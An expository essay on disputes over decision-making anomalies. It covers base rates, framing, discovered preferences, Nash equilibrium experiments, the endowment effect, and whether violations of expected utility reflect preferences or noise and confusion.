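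Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, largely sides with Kahneman and Tversky on single events, but thinks Gigerenzer's best argument is that representativeness is a label researchers can fit to almost any result after the event, because nobody has specified when people rely on it or how it works. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured. They had asked one group to rank descriptions by how well they fitted Linda and other groups to rank them by probability, and the average rankings had a correlation of 0.98. This is evidence that resemblance drove the answers in that problem, but it does not predict which other problems will have the same effect.

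### Natural frequencies

A third dispute from 1996 concerned base rates, meaning how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Collins reports that about half of those asked, doctors included, say that someone who tests positive has a 95 per cent chance of being ill, although the right answer is about 2 per cent.

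Leda Cosmides and John Tooby restated the problem as counts of people. Of 1,000 Americans, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people test positive too. When asked how many of those who test positive are ill, 76 per cent of participants gave the right answer, about one in 50. Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies, because they resemble what a person would tally from experience, and points out that they require less arithmetic. He reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could use conditional probabilities to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, and that 87 per cent could after learning to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. College students improved from 10 to 90 per cent after a two-hour course and were still at 90 per cent three months later.

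Kahneman and Tversky accepted that counts help, and gave the same explanation as for the heart attack question, that counts make it easier to see one group inside another. But they denied that counts eliminate the errors. In one of Gigerenzer's own experiments, volunteers drew personality descriptions at random and judged whether each belonged to an engineer or a lawyer. Their answers still differed from the correct ones by between 6.6 and 15.5 percentage points, in the direction that resemblance would predict. Gigerenzer did not dispute that judgements of frequency can go wrong, and said he and his colleagues had developed models of when they do.

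The teaching results are strong evidence that these errors are less stubborn than visual illusions, but they don't make the errors right answers. A doctor who tells a healthy patient that she is almost certainly ill has misled her. Gigerenzer agrees that people without statistical training generally fail when they get the information as conditional probabilities, but he objects to the conclusion that people can't do better.

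### What a frame tells a listener

The defence is most persuasive for framing, where two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. More people agree to an operation when a doctor says that 90 per cent of patients are alive five years later than when the doctor says that 10 per cent are dead. Tversky and Kahneman held that rational choices should not depend on how the options are described, a principle they called invariance.

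Each statement logically implies the other, but a doctor has to choose one, and that choice can be informative. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson gave people the survival rates with and without a treatment and asked how they would describe the results. When fewer patients survived without the treatment, between 80 and 94 per cent described the outcome in terms of survival. When more survived without it, people mentioned deaths more often. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie showed the same thing with water. They put a full glass and an empty one on a table, and asked people to pour half the water into the empty glass and then place the "half empty" glass at the edge of the table. Most people moved the glass that had been full.

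A listener can use this information by following Bayes' rule. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that the doctor believes strongly in an operation. Doctors who believe in it talk about survival nine times out of ten, and the others do so half of the time. On hearing "90 per cent survive", the patient should raise the probability that the doctor believes in it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. On hearing "10 per cent die", they should lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17 per cent. Someone who responds to the frame this way is not violating any rule of probability. In an experiment, the frame is not evidence of what a doctor believes, because the researcher assigns it at random, but volunteers don't know that.

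Similar inferences may explain the most famous framing problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, and the second as one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will, most people prefer the second. Gigerenzer points out that the problem always describes the gamble in full, but mentions only the saved or only the dead for the certain option. Some people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. When researchers spelled out that 200 would be saved and 400 would not, he reports, the difference between the frames disappeared in study after study.

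Kahneman and Tversky had always accepted that different wordings make people think differently, but they disagreed with Gigerenzer over whether this is a failing. They wrote in 1984 that framing effects "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". If completing the description is enough to remove the effect in the disease problem, that problem no longer supports the comparison with illusions well.

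This explanation does not apply to every framing effect. The Rotterdam students were more likely to refuse a gamble when its description included a loss, although the final amounts were the same. Both descriptions listed every outcome, so the students had no missing information to guess at.

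## Do the violations survive practice, stakes and clear instructions?

The students in Rotterdam knew every amount and every probability, but they were making unfamiliar choices over a few euros. Someone who makes the design charge would give these choices little weight, because economists apply their theory to experienced people with something to lose. Experimenters can test this objection by adding practice, money or explanation and seeing whether the violations go away.

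### When should the theory hold?

Binmore wrote in 1999 that he would expect economic theory to predict behaviour in a laboratory if the problem is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate, and people have enough time to adjust by trial and error. He compared testing the theory without these conditions to trying to refute chemistry by mixing reagents in dirty test tubes.

In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, Harrison (1994) called the evidence against expected utility theory "either uninformative or unconvincing" and said that better experiments tended to support the theory. He complained, among other things, that subjects often lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly. Suppose an experimenter offers $3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4, and later a 25 per cent chance of $3 or a 20 per cent chance of $4. The later choice is the earlier one with both chances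 divided by four, so under the independence axiom anyone who takes the certain $3 should also take the 25 per cent chance of $3. Many people switch to the chance of $4, which economists call the common ratio effect. But someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average loses an average of 20 cents by choosing wrongly in the first pair and five cents in the second.

The economist Charles Plott gave the fullest version of the argument, which became known as the discovered preference hypothesis, in 1996. In this view, people have coherent preferences but do not always know which actions satisfy them. Biases can affect their choices in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they come to choose in line with their preferences.

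Kahneman and Tversky made a similar point in their 1979 article on prospect theory, as Sugden (2024) notes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. The article concedes that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, but often get no chance to notice. It offers no evidence for this, and Sugden suspects that the concession was a tactic to get past the critics. In a 1996 reply to Plott, Kahneman compared the hypothesis to a theory of vision that explains only illusions and takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, which shows that they use blur to judge distance. This is a good reason to study errors, but it does not settle whether they fade with practice.

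Binmore's conditions also limit the theory's use outside the laboratory. If economists don't expect it to predict how novices behave in an experiment, they can hardly use it to predict how novices choose a mortgage. Binmore accepted this, and thought economists had already got into enough trouble by promising more than they could deliver.

Levine is more optimistic about how often the conditions hold. His favourite example is rush-hour traffic, which is a Nash equilibrium because experienced commuters have tried so many routes that nobody can find a quicker one. He once left a slow boulevard in Los Angeles to get round a large truck, and after ten minutes on side streets he was behind the same truck. He concedes that laboratory players may need 10, 50 or even 500 rounds to reach equilibrium, but argues that people elsewhere can adjust much faster. For example, long experience had taught airline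 crews to comply with hijackers, but on 11 September 2001 the passengers and crew of United Airlines Flight 93 attacked theirs 71 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center.

These people had learned by telephone that following the old advice would kill them, so they had a strong reason to abandon it. Commuters also get a clear result every morning. People saving for retirement get neither such a clear warning nor such regular feedback.

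### One choice for real money

To test the discovered preference hypothesis, an experimenter has to separate the effects of practice from other effects. In the usual experiment on risk, each subject makes many different choices and the experimenter pays for one of them. If people discover their preferences through practice, one task may affect what they do in the next. *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 2001) therefore argues for giving each subject only one distinct choice task with real payoffs. A violation then appears as a difference between groups who face different choices.

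Tests with this design produced the same violations of independence as other studies, including the common ratio effect and the common consequence effect (the pattern in the Allais problem), so the violations do not depend on subjects confusing one task with another. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues also tested people with repeated, paid experience of the tasks, sometimes in a market, and that violations of expected utility often persisted. Those tests address a possible objection from supporters of Plott, that people who make only one choice have had little chance to learn.

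Some violations shrink with practice. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly faced similar gambles. Those who saw the outcome after each choice came closer to weighting outcomes by their actual probabilities, as expected utility requires, while those who got no immediate feedback did not. This supports Plott, though it also suggests that thinking hard about a gamble doesn't have the same effect as seeing how it turns out.

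Even when an anomaly fades, people may not have discovered an underlying preference. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden suggested in 2003 that traders may simply move towards the prices they see, an effect they called shaping. Suppose two people would each pay $4 for a lottery ticket, but one trades in a market where the price is $6 and the other where it is $3. If their bids drift towards those prices, each person may look more consistent over time, but they can't both be discovering the same underlying value. Bids in the 2003 experiment did tend to follow earlier prices.

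Kahneman gave Sugden informal examples of one inconsistency that reflection can settle and one that it can't. People who imagine losing a theatre ticket often say they would not buy another, but those who imagine losing the same amount of cash say they would still buy one. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about the ticket first and then the cash, people often switched to buying, and when they asked in the opposite order, people stuck with buying. The disease problem describes the same programme as either saving 200 people or letting 400 die. People who saw that they had answered its two versions inconsistently were "dumbfounded" and did not feel that either answer was the true one. If Kahneman's observations are right, Plott's hypothesis fits the ticket problem but not the disease problem.

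### Fifty elections

Levine's best example of theory working after practice is the voting experiment he ran with Thomas Palfrey, in which each student took part in fifty elections. One party had two-thirds of the voters in some elections and a majority of one in others. For each type, Levine and Palfrey calculated how often the result should be a tie or a one-vote win, and how often the smaller party should win. They based these predictions on the number of voters, the prize and the range of voting costs, and adjusted nothing to fit the data. Levine reports that the theory was very accurate, but the original article, *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007), qualifies this. As Nash equilibrium predicted, the students voted less in larger electorates, more when they could expect a close result, and more often if they belonged to the smaller party. But turnout was lower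 than predicted in small electorates and higher in large ones.

Individual students also departed from the theory. In equilibrium, each party member votes if their cost of voting is below a certain threshold and otherwise stays at home. *You Can Fool Some of the People…*, a chapter of Levine's book, shows that many students voted when they should have abstained, or abstained when they should have voted, though these mistakes partly cancelled out.

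Another laboratory study, *What makes voters turn out*, found a pattern that is harder to explain as random error. Subjects voted less when they expected a heavy defeat, as the theory predicts, but the more confident they were of winning, the more they voted, even when they expected a landslide. Someone who votes only to change the result has no reason to vote more when a landslide win is likely. The researchers could rule out risk aversion, loss aversion, regret and a sense of duty as explanations.

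### A market that settled at 65

Levine also uses a market experiment by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger to argue that experimenters sometimes misread the theory. Five producers each decide how much to make before they know the price, which falls as their total output rises. If each producer ignores their own effect on the price, each makes 72 units and the price is 60.

But five producers are few enough to affect the price. If one of them cuts output from 72 to 63, the price rises to 61. That producer earns more, because the last few units cost almost as much to make as they sold for. In the Nash equilibrium, all five make about 63 units and the price is about 65. Levine says that prices in the experiment settled near 65. He says that Sutan and Willinger expected 60, so they treated this as a small contradiction of theory, and that the subjects were "cleverer here than the experimenters".

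Levine is right about the theory but not quite fair to the experimenters. Sutan and Willinger (2003), in *Prévision de prix et coordination par les croyances*, an earlier paper in French, had already calculated the price of 65. In the version of the market that Levine describes, 62 per cent of prices were closer to 65 than to any other benchmark, 24 per cent were closest to 80, the price if the producers acted as a cartel, and 14 per cent were closest to 60. Sutan and Willinger described producing less than the competitive amount as a classic result. In a different version of the market, prices were about as often closest to 60 as to 65.

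Levine cites a 2004 paper, and Sutan's doctoral thesis, *Une investigation expérimentale des capacités éductives des agents* (2005), has a chapter with almost the same title. That chapter does mainly compare prices with 60 and describes them as slightly too high. In the three markets of the kind Levine describes, where subjects did not have to forecast the price, Sutan estimated that prices were heading for 64.4, 68.2 and 66.2, which are closer to 65 than to 60, as Levine says.

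The thesis also tests Levine's explanation more directly. Sutan changed the rules so that the price each producer received depended only on what the others produced. Nobody could then gain by holding back output, so the Nash equilibrium price was also 60. Prices stayed around 60 from the beginning, instead of falling towards it from above.

Sutan and Willinger's check on whether individual subjects were consistent has a similar problem. In some markets subjects also forecast the price, and a decision counted as a best response if it was the most profitable output at the forecast price. Only about a quarter of decisions qualified. But the calculation wrongly assumes that a producer cannot affect the price. It requires someone who forecast a price of 65 to make 93 units, so a subject who forecast 65 and made 63 units, the Nash equilibrium output, would have failed. Output varied a great deal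 from subject to subject, so this error cannot explain every failure.

The market helped the subjects correct their mistakes. If they all expect a high price, they all produce a lot and the price collapses, so they quickly see that they were wrong. In a market for shares, traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up, so their mistake looks correct. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, compared the two situations by paying 78 people, in markets of six, to predict prices. Prices settled quickly near the equilibrium when high forecasts lowered the price, but could swing widely or stay away from it when high forecasts raised the price. Practice leads people to the rational outcome more reliably when a shared mistake moves the price against them.

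### A game played once

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported one of the clearest failures of Nash equilibrium, using a version of matching pennies. In the ordinary game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the winner gets 80 and the loser gets 40, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with equal probability. Players in the experiment came close, choosing one option 48 per cent of the time and the other 52 per cent.

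Goeree and Holt then raised one of the first player's prizes from 80 to 320. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

If the second player chooses Left with probability q, Top gives the first player 40 + 280q on average, and Bottom gives 80 − 40q. The first player is willing to randomise only if these averages are equal, so q must be one-eighth. The second player's payoffs have not changed, so that player is still willing to randomise only if the first chooses Top half the time. In equilibrium, then, quadrupling the first player's prize changes only the second player's behaviour.

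In the experiment, 96 per cent of first players chose Top when the prize was 320, but only 8 per cent did when it was 44, though the equilibrium prediction was 50 per cent in both games. Second players were much closer to equilibrium. In the game with the larger prize, 16 per cent chose Left, compared with a prediction of 12.5 per cent.

Almost all the first players made the more profitable choice, so this result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. With the prize of 320, second players chose Left 16 per cent of the time, so Top earned 84.8 on average and Bottom 73.6. With the prize of 44, they chose Left 80 per cent of the time, so Bottom earned 48 and Top 43.2. The second players who picked Left when the prize was 320 made the costly mistake, earning about 42 on average when Right would have earned about 78.

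The subjects played only once, so a defender of the design charge would not expect them to reach equilibrium, as Levine himself points out. In the 1990s, Jack Ochs had people play games of this type many times, and they still favoured the option with the larger prize, though by a much smaller margin. Practice seems to remove most but not all of this anomaly.

### When costly errors are rarer

Nash equilibrium assumes that people never make mistakes, even when a mistake costs them next to nothing. Richard McKelvey and Palfrey relaxed this assumption in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium. In this model people make errors, but the more an error costs, the less often they make it. If two options have expected utilities U and V, the ratio of their probabilities is

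P(first) / P(second) = exp[λ(U − V)],

where λ measures how sensitive people are to the difference. When λ is zero, people choose at random. As it rises they choose the better option more often, and as it becomes very large they behave as in a Nash equilibrium. With a λ of 0.03, a person picks an option worth 30 units more than the alternative 71 per cent of the time, and one worth 100 units more 95 per cent of the time.

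The model still requires correct beliefs, so players allow for each other's errors. In the game with the prize of 320, errors push second players from choosing Left one time in eight towards half the time. This makes Top more attractive, so first players choose it more than half the time, as they did in the experiment.

But in the model the share choosing Top peaks at about 85 per cent, well short of 96 per cent, when λ is about 0.03. At that point the model predicts that 30 per cent of second players will choose Left, nearly twice as many as did. With more noise, everyone's choices become closer to random. Levine gets a better fit by also assuming that players are altruistic. He acknowledges that the basic model accounts for what players lose by departing from selfish play, but not for what generous or spiteful players gain from it.

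Quantal response equilibrium did better in the voting experiment. With a single value of λ for all the students, it fitted individual choices well, along with the excess of voters in large electorates and the shortage in small ones. According to Levine and Palfrey, it can also account for substantial turnout in very large elections, which partly answers Collins's objection that the theory behind the experiment fails in a presidential election. But the experimenters had to estimate λ from the students' choices, so the model loses the advantage of predicting everything in advance.

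Small errors can also have large effects on a market. Levine says that when he auctions a jar containing $3 in pennies to about thirty friends, it typically sells for about $10. People who badly overestimate the number of pennies make the highest bids, so the winner usually loses money, which economists call the winner's curse. In a Nash equilibrium, bidders would not lose money on average, because anyone can avoid a loss by bidding nothing. But if each bidder has even a small chance of bidding far too much, someone in a large enough crowd almost certainly will. The auction price depends on that worst mistake, so mistakes don't tend to offset one another as they do in an election.

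### Mugs, lotteries and sports cards

The criticism of experimental design had its best-known success with the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more when one owns it. In 2005, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the gap between buying and selling prices in experiments such as the Cornell mug experiment arose because participants misunderstood how to state a price. Experimenters often ask an owner for the lowest price they would accept and then draw a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as the owner's, the owner sells at the random price.

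People do best under this rule by stating their true value. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner, who asks for $7 out of a habit of haggling. If the random price is $6, the owner keeps the mug and misses a gain of $1. If it is $8, the owner sells for $8, the same as if they had asked for $5. Buyers who offer too little can miss out in a similar way. People who haggle out of habit will therefore produce a gap between buying and selling prices even if owning the mug does not change how much they value it.

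Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing rule carefully, trained their subjects, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their decisions anonymous. The gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared. They concluded that subjects' misconceptions, rather than a special attachment to what people own, could account for the earlier results.

Andrea Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment in a 2011 paper. They also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lottery tickets under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds had shown a gap for lotteries too, but their article did not report those results. Plott and Zeiler replied that these rounds were for training and could not provide a clean test.

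That is a reasonable objection to the original practice rounds, but a weaker answer to the new experiment. If training had removed people's misconceptions about the pricing rule, it should have helped with lotteries as well as mugs, since both used the same rule. The dispute leaves the mug experiment as poor evidence for a general endowment effect, but does not show that poor instructions explain every gap between buying and selling prices.

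John List studied practice acquired outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave visitors one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he chose at random who got which, about half of them should have wanted to swap. Inexperienced collectors seldom did, but dealers and experienced collectors swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. When List returned later, collectors who had gained experience were also less reluctant to swap. In later work he found a similar pattern with mugs and chocolate bars, so the effect of experience extended beyond the goods people usually traded.

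These results are the best evidence that ordinary experience can remove an anomaly. They also show that this may take a lot of experience, since even the novices were interested enough in collecting to attend the show. The results do not establish that novices had a standard preference all along, because trading may change how people see an object instead of correcting a mistake about how much they want it. A dealer may think of any object as something to exchange, and Kahneman, Thaler and Jack Knetsch had said from the start that people do not feel the loss of goods they hold for resale.

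### A month's income for the right answer

In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and coauthors tested whether low stakes explain errors of reasoning by comparing three groups drawn from 1,236 university students in Nairobi. One group had no financial incentive, another could earn a normal laboratory payment, and the third could earn about a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income. The tasks involved four well-known errors: neglecting base rates, anchoring on an irrelevant number, failing to think through hypothetical cases, and accepting a tempting but wrong answer.

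The largest payments made students spend about 40 per cent longer on their answers, so the money got their attention. But their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and high stakes did not come close to removing the error in any of the tasks. This is strong evidence against the claim that people make such mistakes because they can't be bothered to think. Raising the stakes does not test learning, since a student who tries harder still doesn't find out which method is right.

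Stakes have a larger effect on what people are willing to give up. In an ultimatum experiment published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and coauthors had villagers in north-east India divide sums of up to many months' pay. They designed the game to encourage low offers so that they would have enough to study. Responders refused the same percentage offer less often as the sum grew, and at the highest stakes they refused almost no offers. This supports the selfish model when the sums are large, but it doesn't make refusals at low stakes a mistake. Someone may be willing to pay $2 to punish a stingy proposer but unwilling to pay a month's wages. Practice at ordinary stakes has less effect on refusals.

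Instruction has improved people's answers to probability problems more than money has. Gigerenzer's two-hour course in natural frequencies helped students far more than the offer of a month's income for correct answers helped participants in Nairobi.

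## Are the anomalies preferences, or noise and confusion?

Economists can respond to a failed prediction by making the theory allow for mistakes, as well as by using practice, money or instruction to make people better at the task. Strictly speaking, someone who chooses one gamble over another on Monday and reverses the choice on Tuesday violates expected utility theory, but people often do this. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich the same choices between gambles eleven times each, mixed in with others. The students picked the same option all eleven times in only 42 per cent of cases, and every student switched at least once. Economists don't think people are infallible, so a benchmark that leaves out error may be unfair even if its account of preferences is right.

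### A reversal without a change of preference

The common ratio effect shows how much this can matter. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 80 per cent of people chose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65 per cent chose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

In expected utility theory, dividing both chances by four should not reverse anyone's preference, but it does shrink the gap between the two options. Suppose Maria's utility is the square root of the money, and that, as in quantal response equilibrium, she makes fewer errors when they cost more. If the odds that she picks the better option are e^(d/3) to 1, where d is the difference in expected utility, her choices look like this:

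| Choice | Utility of safer option | Utility of riskier option | Difference | Chance she picks the safer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of $4,000 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 4.2 | 80% |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 59% |

Maria prefers the safer option in both choices. Yet among 100 people with the same preferences, about 33 would choose the certain $3,000 and then the riskier gamble, and only about 12 would choose the riskier option first and then the safer one. An experimenter who expects errors to be equally common in both directions would conclude that these people violate the independence axiom.

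Errors of this kind can only pull choices towards an even split, so they can't produce Kahneman and Tversky's 65 per cent majority for the riskier gamble if everyone is like Maria. But they can in a mixed population. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer the safer option in both problems and 30 prefer the riskier one. In the first problem, the 70 all choose what they prefer and 10 of the 30 take the sure money by mistake, so 80 take it in total. In the second, the 30 all choose what they prefer and the 70 choose at random, so half of them join the 30 and 65 take the riskier gamble. These figures match Kahneman and Tversky's exactly, even though everyone has consistent preferences and nobody picks their less preferred option more than half the time. The explanation is contrived, because each group has to make errors only in the problem where the other makes none, but we can't rule it out from the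 percentages alone.

### Looking for a preference behind the noise

To get round this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked for valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. For example, an experimenter can ask how much money for certain is as good as an 80 per cent chance of $30, and then how much money at a 40 per cent chance is as good as a 32 per cent chance of $30. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both questions. People may be less accurate on the second, but their errors should balance out if they are as likely to go too high as too low.

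In an online experiment with 900 participants, the team found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect seems to reveal, although individuals varied widely. The same participants also made ordinary choices between gambles, and the team showed that noise could produce the effect in people whose valuations showed no sign of the preference. If this were all the evidence, the criticism of experimental design would hold for one of the two most famous violations of expected utility.

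Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that the result depends on where the noise comes from. Maria makes her errors after working out what each gamble is worth. If instead her liking for $4,000 varied from day to day, dividing both chances by four would not change her ranking on any given day. She should then choose the safer option equally often in both problems, so a fall from 80 to 59 per cent would count against expected utility. They think varying tastes are the better way to add randomness to the theory, partly because people with Maria's kind of error sometimes choose an option that is worse whatever their attitude to risk. That is a weak objection to using her kind of error in a descriptive model, since many of the Dutch adults in Choi and colleagues' experiment did choose such options.

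They also propose checking whether the majority switches sides, a test that works under either account of the noise. In the 143 experimental designs that Pavlo Blavatskyy and coauthors had collected, the majority switched as the common ratio effect predicts in 41 per cent and the other way in 7 per cent. In the choices from the 2024 experiment, each kind of switch occurred 10 per cent of the time. This test would also wrongly reject expected utility for my mixed population of 70 and 30, but allowing for every such possibility makes it almost impossible to reject expected utility. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who obeyed prospect theory, a test that made all those allowances detected the departure from expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

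Valuations can mislead as well. If someone with square-root utility misjudges a gamble's utility by 0.4 in either direction, they will value the 80 per cent chance of $30 at $15.86 or $22.87, an average of $19.36. In the scaled-down question, the same error moves their answer further, to $11.44 or $28.96, and the average is $20.20. In this example the distortion makes the common ratio effect look stronger, so it can't explain why the 2024 experiment found no such effect. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that other patterns of error could produce any pair of averages. The economists Shubatt and Yang argue that difficulty distorts valuations, and that this could account for the missing effect.

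The Zurich experiment avoids assumptions about the form of the noise by using decision times. People generally decide faster when they have a stronger preference. A student counts as revealing a preference for the safer option if, by every cut-off time, they had chosen it at least as often as the riskier one. Any model in a very broad family that fits such a student's answers must rank the safer option higher, as long as its errors average out to zero.

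This method identified a preference in almost 90 per cent of cases. The students chose, for instance, between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 21 francs, and between the same prizes with both probabilities cut to a quarter. Among those whose preferences it identified in both problems, between 9 and 14 per cent, depending on the prizes, preferred the riskier option when the other was certain, and between 52 and 65 per cent preferred it when the chances were smaller. The Allais pattern also appeared in two of three versions of that problem. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, had already found that random noise could not explain most individuals' departures from independence.

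McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who ran the valuation test, have since found the common ratio effect too. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they collected valuations and choices from 2,102 people, using 20 combinations of probabilities. The effect appeared near Kahneman and Tversky's original numbers, became stronger as the second pair of chances got smaller, and disappeared when they were only slightly smaller than the first. In problems like Allais's, people behaved roughly as Allais expected when the larger prize was very likely. When it was less likely, they tended to do the reverse, choosing the gamble over a certain prize but the safer option when neither was certain.

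Experimenters had therefore been looking where the effect was easiest to find. This may be fair, because even a person who obeys prospect theory would switch in only 383 of the 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities that Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated. One well-chosen counterexample is also enough to refute an axiom that is supposed to hold everywhere. But such a counterexample doesn't show how often people violate the axiom, and an economist who builds the effect into a model of every risky decision is going beyond the evidence.

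### The fourfold pattern, with and without risk

A mistake that always leans the same way will also show up as a stable preference in the Zurich method, so ruling out random noise does not establish that people have a taste for certainty. Oprea investigated this possibility using a different set of anomalies, which Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

| | 10 per cent chance | 90 per cent chance |
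|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | People value it at more than $2.50, so they seem to like risk | People value it at less than $22.50, so they seem to dislike risk |
| Losing $25 | People would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it, so they seem to dislike risk | People would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it, so they seem to like risk |

Prospect theory attributes the pattern to people giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A person who overweights a 10 per cent chance will find a lottery ticket attractive and a small risk of disaster alarming.

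Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea called a "deterministic mirror", it would pay the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which for this set was exactly $22.50. Subjects compared each set with a series of certain amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed how much they valued it. They did this for twelve lotteries and their mirrors.

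Mirrors involve no risk, so valuing one at anything other than its exact payoff is a mistake. But the mistakes made by the 184 people in the main experiment followed the fourfold pattern, which was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People also behaved as if they were loss averse, about 80 per cent as strongly as in lotteries. A mirror with 50 boxes of −$10 and 50 boxes of $12 pays a certain $1, but on average people wanted more than $12 in the winning boxes before they would accept it.

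People who showed the pattern more strongly in lotteries tended to show it more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came entirely from people's attitude to risk, they should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent of subjects did. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference is a response to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

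If the anomalies come from confusion, they give little support to the straw-man charge, because people are failing an easier test than expected utility. A person can agree that $22.50 is worth $22.50 without accepting the independence axiom. Prospect theory would still describe what people do but would get the reasons wrong, which matters for policy. Someone who overpays for an extended warranty because they hate losses may be getting what they want. If they overpay because they can't work out what the warranty is worth, a clearer description might save them money.

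### Did the subjects understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and blamed the experimental design. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake in the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was its exact payoff or close to it, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory. Across the experiments, 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

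Confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between nothing and $25 will choose $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far too little for a 90 per cent chance. Careless answers on this scale therefore look like probability weighting, much as middling guesses in the causes-of-death study looked like a fear of rare hazards.

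Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, and that mistakes became much rarer as people got feedback. Among people who made no mistakes, the average valuation of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and the link between a person's errors in mirrors and in lotteries was still strong. Oprea argued that the median hides this.

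Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the median and the average can differ. Suppose that 60 people in 100 value a $2.50 mirror correctly, 30 say $10 and 10 say $1. The median is $2.50, but the average is $4.60. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of the departures from the exact payoff went in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would mostly err in that direction too, because a scale from nothing to $25 has nine times as much room above $2.50 as below it. The direction of the errors therefore doesn't show that people share a particular way of simplifying the problem. If most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly but not lotteries, something about risk itself must be affecting them.

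Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, also found that people who gave coherent answers valued the mirrors much closer to their exact payoffs. Sohn found that 55 per cent of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes, far more than Banki's team counted, but Sohn and Banki's team both attribute much of the original result to random answers.

A simpler design would offer a choice such as $2.50 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $25. Random answers would pull the results towards an even split, so they could not create a majority for either option. Two experiments with mirrors have used such choices. In one, cited by Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. In the other, Wu found large differences. According to Simonsohn, Wu's participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between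 lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors. Even so, only about half chose the lottery with a 10 per cent chance, so the results do not fit prospect theory perfectly.

Oprea and Simonsohn agree that errors can look like preferences, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. Oprea also denies wanting to reject prospect theory, which has always been a descriptive theory, and says the question is what it describes. The original mirror experiments are good evidence that misunderstanding a task can produce the fourfold pattern, but much weaker evidence that misunderstanding produced the pattern in simpler experiments.

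### Not knowing what a gamble is worth

People can understand the instructions and still be unsure of their answer. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured this doubt, which they called cognitive uncertainty, by asking people how sure they were that their decision was the best one for them. The less certain people were, the less their valuations of a prize changed with its probability. Making a problem more complicated had a similar effect. Cognitive uncertainty also predicted errors in judging evidence, including neglect of base rates, so anomalies that textbooks treat separately may share a cause.

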